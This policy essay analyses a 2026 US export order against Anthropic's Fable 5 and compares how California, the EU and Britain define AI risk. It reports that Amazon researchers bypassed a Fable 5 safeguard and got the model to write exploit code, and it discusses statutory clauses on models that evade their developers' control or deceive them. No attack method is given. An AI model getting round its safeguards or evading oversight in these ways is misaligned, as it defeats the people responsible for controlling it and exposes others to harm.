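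The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds in its letter, according to law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some factual basis for concern about those services, given the models' reported capabilities, but knows of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to restrict people from other countries, such as Canada or Denmark.

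The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in California is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule covers engineers on work visas but not permanent residents.

It is less clear that chatting with a model releases any technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers what the department might have meant to control. Model weights fit export law most easily, and the Biden administration had already tried to control them in 2025. But Fable 5's weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses it, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign staff. The department could instead treat dangerous answers as technology, since the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled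 item, such as software for cyberattacks. This reading would cover a working exploit but not a recipe or a sales report, and it would justify a complete ban only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.

The broadest reading is that any access to the model is an export. That would depart from the Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier advice on rented computing power, which Mayer Brown reads as also covering remote access to cloud software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

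Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it went beyond what the statute allows. The government lifted the controls soon afterwards, and whether the statute allows such an order is still unsettled. The November 2026 chip rule avoids this question by licensing the sale of chips to a data centre rather than their rental.

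On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't need one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not fully answer the representatives, because the department had also invoked the section on emerging technologies, which has its own requirements.

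### What the bypass added

Both sides eventually agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagreed about what an attacker would gain.

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the former White House AI czar, argued the government's case. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reported his claim that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to fix the problem or pull the model.

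In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said the bypass had revealed a few minor, already known flaws. The company had received only verbal evidence, and it argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tried could do that too, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

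Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its product back, but two outside experts who knew some of the evidence took its side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved, said the findings did not look unique to Anthropic's models.

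Measured against other public models, then, the bypass added almost nothing. The government's position makes more sense if the baseline is Mythos. An official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. On this view, the flaws Amazon found matter less than the abilities the safeguards were holding back. If officials saw, say, a 2% chance that someone could extend the bypass until Fable 5 did everything Mythos 5 does, the risk of giving the public the best hacking tool in the world might justify a pause, even though the flaws in the report would be useless to an attacker.

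That argument depends on evidence that the bypass could be extended, and nobody has published any. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a way to unlock a wide range of abilities. Amazon's finding shows that such testing misses things, though what it missed here seems small.

Semafor reported that US officials were also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. An export order fits that concern better than it fits a faulty safeguard, which an American criminal could exploit as easily as a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, the order would have left Fable 5, fault included, available to some 300 million Americans.

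Officials seem to have used two framings, neither of which explains the whole order. The danger cited in the letter, foreign military intelligence, is an old one that a better model would speed up. The "Mythos level" bar comes closer to a new-class framing because it makes a level of ability something to control, regardless of who has it.

### What nobody outside can check

The government has not published either of Lutnick's letters, but several news organisations obtained copies. Freifeld (2026), who saw the first letter for Reuters, reported that Lutnick warned of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, said he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick named a type of risk without giving the facts behind it.

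Amazon's report is also private, as is whatever analysis the government did. Kessler told the July hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, and strong safeguards can still be too weak for a very dangerous model. Publishing the evaluation would help resolve the apparent conflict.

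The secrecy made it easy to suspect a political motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability.

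Sacks denied that the order continued the quarrel with the Defense Department. He wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that Anthropic would not cooperate with a reasonable safety request. Reece (2026), a software developer who quoted the post, accepted that this might be true but thought the mistrust must have influenced the decision anyway.

Punishing Anthropic was probably not the government's only aim, since it asked OpenAI to hold back a model two weeks after the order and let Anthropic's models return within three weeks. But Anthropic received an order backed by a threat of prosecution, rather than a request like OpenAI's, and had only an afternoon to respond. A company on better terms with Washington might have been given more time.

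### Costs and gains

Users lost access for almost three weeks to Fable 5, which Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's other models kept working, so for most users this was an inconvenience. Security teams had more reason to object, and nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed an open letter that Stamos organised against the order. In Axios's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Developers who fear the same treatment could make their models worse at finding flaws, while attackers would still have Chinese models.

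The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's best models for two weeks. Some of them may have been best placed to fix the fault. A permanent rule like this would do far more damage, since American AI companies rely heavily on researchers from abroad.

Allied governments and companies waited longer than American institutions to regain access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the models had stunted some allies' cyber capabilities. When the controls ended on June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign Glasswing partners. European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington, which could cause lasting harm if they decide to buy from someone else.

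In return, the government got a fix for the particular bypass. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The security benefit looks small because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws.

Anthropic's promises are worth more. The company will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extends work the two sides had been doing for nearly two years, and the June 2 order might have produced some of it without a shutdown. But Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitment to work on "protocols and standards" when he eased the controls,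 so the pressure probably had some effect.

The episode also led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to start drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher the further it takes a user beyond existing tools, the more kinds of attack it helps with, the less work it takes to use and the easier it is to obtain. The first criterion measures marginal risk against a baseline that includes other, weaker models. If the two sides had agreed on this test by June 11, they could have debated the same question on June 12. Officials worried about what a bypass might lead to would still want a fifth criterion, because the scale measures only what someone has already unlocked.

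### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied because it saw this as the best route to a wider release, but did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Officials approved the broad launch on July 8. The delay lasted less than two weeks and OpenAI knew about it before launch, so it was far less disruptive than the recall of a model already in use.

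The White House finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office had declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy.

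There are decent reasons to classify the test itself. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and a list of what the NSA considers dangerous would interest foreign spies. Those reasons don't extend to the rules on who must apply, how long a review takes or how a company can object. Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing them with other governments.

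The framework leaves out open-weight models, stating that nothing in it restricts them once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Companies may submit closed models for review before release. The risk would justify nearly the opposite approach, because Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening and re-release it with a better filter, which nobody can do with published weights.

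One practical argument for the exemption is that many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would not volunteer for an American review. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. That doesn't explain why American open-weight models are also exempt. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a few closed companies dominating AI more than it fears Chinese competition, which could explain the broader exemption. But those companies may still benefit. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out when they previewed the document.

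### Is it licensing?

The June 2 order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security pointed out that the president would have needed a statute to create one anyway. The export order relied on a different law, so it does not formally contradict that disclaimer.

The case for calling it licensing rests on what companies now expect if they refuse a request. A person familiar with the events told Axios on June 13 that this was already "a de-facto licensing regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank critical of the administration, makes the argument at length. Its best evidence is that OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 on request two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

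Asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of a model if they don't follow the June order's pathway. The process is meant to be voluntary, but it isn't very voluntary if companies can be penalized for staying out. The penalty's legal basis is doubtful, however, and if a company sued, a court might find that BIS cannot impose it. So far the large developers have preferred to cooperate.

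If this is licensing, it lacks most of the safeguards that make licensing tolerable. A medical device company can read the FDA's test, choose a predicate device and appeal, whereas an AI developer faces a classified threshold. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could quietly favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a powerful model. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under the present arrangement the public might not find out if it did.

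Few of the critics object to the government having the power to restrict models. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Just Security's article on the June 2 order calls for mandatory government review of models' hacking ability, because a voluntary system cannot bind a reckless developer. Hacking ability is easier to test objectively than most AI risks.

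Kessler told the hearing that he expected more rules on frontier releases. But when a Republican member asked whether Congress should look at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement, he replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

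## How California, the EU and Britain define AI risk in law

American AI developers cannot read the federal threshold for a dangerous model because the government has classified it. California and the European Union define AI risk in public statutes, so anyone can check which harms count and which baseline applies. Britain has no such statute and leaves AI to its existing regulators.

### California's three clauses

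California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk partly by size. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute materially to the harm, and it must do so in one of three ways:

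| What the model does | Framing |
|---|---|
| Gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mostly accelerant |
| Carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight | Old crimes, new perpetrator |
| Evades the control of its developer or user | New class |

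Chemical and biological weapons long predate AI, and experts already know how to make some of them. The weapons clause is mainly about other people gaining that ability, though it would also cover a model that helped invent a new pathogen. The control clause has no real precedent, because earlier software, such as a search engine, could not escape its owner's control. Theft and extortion are old crimes, but until now prosecutors have always had a human to charge.

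An expert group on frontier models appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom advised legislators to focus on marginal risk compared with earlier technologies such as search engines. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, presents the definition as following that advice, but it uses both framings in the same paragraph. The paragraph begins by describing all three items as things that used to require expert knowledge and ends by warning that models could commit crimes or evade control "in ways that previous technologies could not".

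The definition leaves out some serious harms that people could commit with AI's help. If five criminals use a model to attack a thousand hospitals, the attack doesn't count as long as they exercise meaningful oversight. The statute doesn't define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether choosing the targets and letting the model do the rest would be enough. The exclusion has some logic, because prosecutors can already charge human hackers. They can also charge human terrorists, but prosecution after a biological attack would come too late to help much.

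The single-incident requirement has a similar effect. A model that helped with 10,000 unrelated thefts of $200,000 each would contribute to $2 billion in losses without meeting the threshold. Accelerants often do damage this way, by making an ordinary harm more common.

### Facts that anyone could find

SB 53 does not count the risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). This exclusion is a marginal-risk test, but it is harder to apply than it looks.

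Suppose that restoring an antique clock, a stand-in for a dangerous task, requires 40 facts, each on a different public website. A hobbyist would need three weeks to find them all. A model collects them on one page in three minutes without adding any new information.

If "information" means the individual facts, the exclusion applies regardless of the three weeks saved. If it means the finished page, the exclusion does not apply, because no public source has the facts in a similar form. The word "form" favours the second reading, as does the committee's analysis, which contrasts a search engine that points people to information with a model that can synthesise it and guide them. But the statute does not settle the question, and a developer could reasonably argue for the first reading.

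The case is easier when the model does more than gather facts. If the hobbyist uploads a photograph of the clock and the model works out which gear is worn, that answer was not on any website. A dangerous equivalent would still have to meet the rest of the definition, which requires expert-level help and a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm.

The exclusion also keeps other AI models out of the baseline, so a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's gives the same answer. Anthropic relied mainly on that argument to defend Fable 5 in June 2026. The rule is useful because, without it, each new model would make the next one look harmless. But if someone posts a chatbot's answer on a blog, the blog is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and the next model to give that answer could be exempt.

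### Reporting without a licence

SB 53 has new-class elements but very little containment. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that any such law should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer chooses its own capability thresholds and can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Late amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Trade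 groups still objected, arguing that the revenue test would miss small companies with dangerous models and citing DeepSeek as an example. That is a fair criticism of a law meant to prevent catastrophes, though smaller frontier developers do have to report incidents.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only after harm has occurred. If thieves copy a model's weights, for instance, the law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. That seems too late, since a warning would be most useful before anyone uses the stolen model.

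The one exception is that a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody has been hurt. The duty applies only if the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This suits a danger with no record of harm, because the first sign of it may be a model's behaviour in the laboratory.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report critical incidents, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million. The version that legislators first passed in 2025 would have allowed $10 million. Illinois goes further than New York and California by requiring independent audits, a safeguard that California dropped. Large frontier developers will need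 an audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### OpenAI's two harm thresholds

OpenAI wrote its 2026 Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with SB 53 and adopted the statute's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The company's 2025 Preparedness Framework set its financial threshold more than a hundred times higher, at hundreds of billions of dollars. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost over $10 billion, which is well above the 2026 threshold but far below the 2025 one.

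OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own practices and sometimes goes beyond the law. However, the law is stricter on the size of harm.

The lower figure has had little effect on the top two tiers for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, which closely follow the High and Critical thresholds that OpenAI designed around much larger harms. OpenAI could argue that a model able to cause a $1 billion disaster can usually cause a bigger one too. But a model might help with a $2 billion attack while remaining below the tier that corresponds to High, and the framework would then give little warning of a risk that might meet the statutory definition.

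OpenAI's wording is also narrower than SB 53's in that it mentions only "greater than 50 fatalities", while the statute counts deaths and serious injuries together. An incident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet California's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI presents its figures as examples of severe harm, so it may count such an incident anyway.

The framework uses two baselines for biological and chemical weapons. Its lowest tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, which is close to SB 53's exclusion. The next tier compares the model with the tools of 2021. An answer that appeared on public websites in 2025 could therefore count as meaningful help compared with 2021 tools, even if it offers no advantage over current public information.

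### Europe's product track

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with familiar and new dangers on separate tracks. The first track covers AI systems in products and in sensitive uses such as hiring, education and border control. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that existing EU law requires an outside body to assess. As part of that assessment, the manufacturer must also meet the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

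This is absorption, with AI-specific rules added to existing product law. The added rules treat AI as a new cause of familiar harms. Lifts could injure people before they contained any AI, and inspectors know how to check them. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the AI Act addresses problems "inherent to AI systems", such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, which older product laws may not cover.

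That regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its biggest concession to absorption is on machinery. Manufacturers would have had to comply with both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, but now they will be covered almost entirely by the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2, 2028.

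The European Parliament had wanted to do the same for every product law on the list, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Negotiators agreed to move only machinery. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, says this change was proposed late and disputed for a long time. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* adds that legislators meant to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the effect depends on rules the Commission still has to adopt.

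Medical devices, lifts and toys remain under both the AI Act and their own sectors' laws for now. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where a sector's own law already has equivalent ones. This seems better than moving whole sectors at once, because officials must compare the two sets of protections before dropping one.

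The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that stops a saw when a hand comes near the blade still qualifies, but software that only adjusts the saw's speed to save electricity does not, unless its failure would endanger someone.

The high-risk rules for sensitive uses will also start later, on December 2, 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for products will start on August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. The European Union says it delayed them mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. But if a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can generally keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The delay therefore gives companies more time to put exempt designs on the market.

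Since December 2, 2026, a stricter part of the Omnibus has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended to produce this material, as well as those that can foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation's stated concern that AI allows "abuse at scale" frames AI as an accelerant, yet the response is a prohibition. The ban restricts what companies supply but leaves them free to develop the underlying ability to generate images.

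### Europe's track for frontier models

The Act's second track covers systemic risk, meaning risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. Unlike California, the EU sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

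The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 probably took around 4 × 10^24 operations, based on the chip hours the company reported, so the model would fall below the Act's threshold.

The baseline in this definition is the most advanced AI models, so it keeps moving, even though the definition looks like a new-class framing. Suppose only two models can find serious flaws in banking software this year, and fifty can next year. The danger to banks would probably grow, since many more people could get such a model. But the risk would be less specific to the most advanced models, so on a strict reading it would be less systemic.

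The training threshold has the opposite problem, because it stays fixed while models grow. The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the safety part of a Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with this track. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for companies to contest the presumption, but the July 2026 amendments did neither.

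### The four named risks

Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks, and they must look for others as well:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

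The weapons and cyber entries both include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious people. This is an accelerant framing, and it covers the five criminals who direct a model's attack on a thousand hospitals, though California's definition may not. Manipulation is also an old harm that AI could make cheaper and more personal, so only loss of control is clearly a new class of harm.

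Three accelerants appear on a track for risks specific to frontier models. The simplest explanation is that "specific" can include old harms that only the best models make easy enough to cause that they threaten a whole society. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking relies on much the same idea.

The Code also adopts the precautionary principle for systemic risks when there isn't enough good data to assess them fully, and directs companies to take current trends in AI development into account. This approach is nearly the opposite of the presumption Andrew Grotto and his co-authors proposed in 2021, which treats AI risks as extensions of older ones until someone proves otherwise.

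### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code reduces the burden for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, called a safe reference model. The earlier model must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on sale before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the earlier model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

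The developer then compares the two models on each systemic risk separately. The developer must not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way. The new model must score no higher on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also have no known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make it more dangerous.

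Suppose a company's large model passed a full assessment, scoring 70% on a biology test and 65% on a hacking test. The company then makes a cheaper, generally weaker version that scores 62% and 60%. This version could qualify on both biological and cyber risk. If its hacking score were 75% instead, it could qualify only on biological risk.

If a model qualifies, the company does not have to get outside evaluators to test it for that risk before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. The company still has to do its own assessment of the model and report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator.

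The test resembles the FDA's comparison of a new medical device with a predicate, and small changes could build up in the same way. The Code does not make clear whether a model that used the exemption can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, ten successive increases of two percentage points would take a score from 60% to 80% without any outside evaluation. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring that every reference model has had outside testing. The exemption does make sense for smaller versions of a well-tested model, because it lets scarce evaluators focus on the models most likely to be dangerous.

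The Code also has a comparative rule for security. A company need not follow the Code's security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The American AI Diffusion Framework exempted some model weights for the same reason, but it measured models by training computation. The Code's comparison of capabilities is more sensible because a well-designed model can outperform one trained with more computation.

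### What the amendments did to the frontier track

The Omnibus kept the definition of systemic risk and neither changed nor delayed the main duties of frontier developers. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties apply to new models from August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU can therefore enforce its rules on largely unfamiliar dangers more than a year before most of its rules on high-risk systems apply.

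Two changes do affect this track. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, but it must still publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and companies can rely on a code it finds adequate. The more important change gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group. The Office can inspect these companies' premises, order them to explain how a system works and fine them.

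National authorities remain responsible for some of these systems, including those in regulated products. The AI Office could therefore supervise a frontier developer's own chatbot, while device regulators would still oversee a medical device built on the same model. This division is reasonable if the AI Office and the device regulators share what they learn about the model.

The AI Office will need more staff to do this well. The Code's drafters wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. They also recommended copying the recruitment methods of Britain's AI Security Institute, which had attracted leading researchers although it "does not even have regulation to enforce".

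### Britain's existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields. The principles cover safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a decision. The white paper had no legal force and gave the regulators no new powers.

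The medicines regulator therefore deals with diagnostic software, the financial regulator with AI in banking, and the Information Commissioner with personal data. The white paper proposed regulating particular uses rather than the technology, so a chatbot for a clothing shop's customers should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps diagnose patients. This approach is nearly pure absorption, and Judge Easterbrook would probably have approved of it.

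The approach works best when a regulator is already responsible for the harm. If a bank's software unfairly rejects loan applicants, officials who understand lending can investigate under laws they have used for years, without having to decide whether the software is new. But no British regulator is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release. The AI Security Institute can test a model, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, but it cannot order a developer to change or withdraw one. The white paper recognised that some risks would fall between regulators and proposed that central government monitor them, though monitoring only helps to identify these gaps.

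On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham addressed the danger that fits this system least, the loss of human control over AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and said countries should agree that humans must always keep control of it. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

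This is a new-class framing, but the proposed response is an international agreement, not yet a restriction. Burnham indicated that the principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. He has a point, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and Britain has limited influence over what they build at home. But the EU has the same problem and still regulates the models these developers offer in Europe. Britain could do the same while the talks continue, starting with a duty to report serious incidents to the institute that already tests the models.

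## Which framing error costs more

Britain cannot order a developer to withdraw a frontier model, while the EU can enforce safety duties on the same company. Either approach could be wrong, and officials have to choose before they know what the models can do. So they need a way to compare the harm of containing a capability that existing defences could have handled with the harm of absorbing one that those defences could not.

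### A break-even probability

A simple formula needs only four inputs:

- **p** is the chance that the capability is a new class.
- **L** is the extra loss if it is a new class and officials absorb it.
- **e** is the share of that loss that containment would prevent.
- **C** is the cost of containment, which society pays whether or not the capability turns out to be new.

Containment prevents an expected loss of p × e × L, so it pays when

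p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × L)

The right-hand side of the second version is the break-even probability. The numbers below are invented, and a unit could be a billion dollars or anything else.

| Policy | L | C | e | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment that works perfectly | 500 | 20 | 1 | 4% |
| Containment that leaks badly | 500 | 20 | 0.1 | 40% |
| A short hold before release | 500 | 2 | 0.05 | 8% |

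Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a capability is new. Perfect containment would prevent an expected loss of 50 units at a cost of 20. The leaky version would cost the same but prevent only 5 units. The short hold would prevent only 2.5 units, but its cost is low enough to make it just about worthwhile. A restriction that costs 20 units and prevents less than 4% of the loss isn't worthwhile even when officials are certain that the capability is new.

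In this example, wrongly absorbing one capability causes a loss of 500 units and wrongly containing one causes a loss of 20, but officials may have many more chances to make the smaller mistake. If they face 100 capabilities and only three are new, containing all 100 perfectly would cause a loss of 2,000 units and prevent a loss of 1,500. Absorbing everything would be the better policy, even though the loss from each of its three mistakes is 25 times as large.

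### What the formula leaves out

Restrictions can also hamper defenders, as they did in most of the cases from encryption to Fable 5. If this happens whether or not the capability is new, it adds to C. It is worse if defenders lose a tool when they need it. Suppose a restriction prevents 10% of L by slowing attackers but adds back 4% by weakening defence. Then e is 0.06, and the break-even probability rises from 40% to 67%. If the restriction hurts defenders more than attackers, containment makes things worse at any probability, and the damage grows with L.

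The formula also ignores whether people can undo a mistake. Officials can lift a bad restriction, but they can't recall a released pathogen. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). An owner who builds on a wilderness can't restore it, but one who waits can still build later. They showed that waiting therefore has a value of its own when the owner expects to learn something useful, even if the owner doesn't mind taking risks.

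That value can be large. Suppose p is 3% and containment would work perfectly at a cost of 20 units. Because p is below the 4% threshold, officials would absorb the capability and accept an expected loss of 15 units. Now suppose they can hold it back for a few months, at a cost of 2 units, while a trial establishes whether it is new. They would then contain it only 3% of the time, so the total expected cost would be 2.6 units.

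However, the same trial would not be worth its cost if containment leaked badly. With e at 0.1, containing a capability that proved to be new would save 50 units at a cost of 20. The chance of needing to contain it is only 3%, so the information is worth 0.9 units, less than the cost of waiting. Evidence is worth waiting for only if officials can act on it. Real trials are also slower and less conclusive than this one, as the 2025 laboratory trial of novices showed.

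Arrow and Fisher's argument supports whichever choice people can reverse, and that isn't always a restriction. Customers who rewrite their software for Huawei's chips may not return to American ones if the US lifts its export controls. The case for waiting is strongest before an open-weight release, because nobody can undo one.

A rule can also stay in force after it stops being useful. Suppose the short hold in the table costs 2 units over four months and does all its good in that time, but stays in force for five years because nobody has to renew it. The cost rises to 30 units, while the most it could prevent is still 25. An expiry date would avoid this. It might also end a useful restriction too soon, but officials could renew the restriction if they had evidence that it was still working. Even repeal may not end the costs, as the leftover export-grade ciphers showed.

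### When the loss is enormous

With a large enough L, the formula can justify almost anything. If L is 5 million units instead of 500, leaky containment at a cost of 20 units is worthwhile at a probability of one in 25,000. At a probability of 4%, it would be worthwhile at a cost of up to 20,000 units. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over the money.

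One reply is that p depends on L. If there is a 5% chance that a model helps someone cause some new kind of harm, the chance that it helps someone kill a billion people is lower, because many more things would have to go right for the attacker. If L is the loss in the worst case, p should be the probability of that worst case, backed by some evidence.

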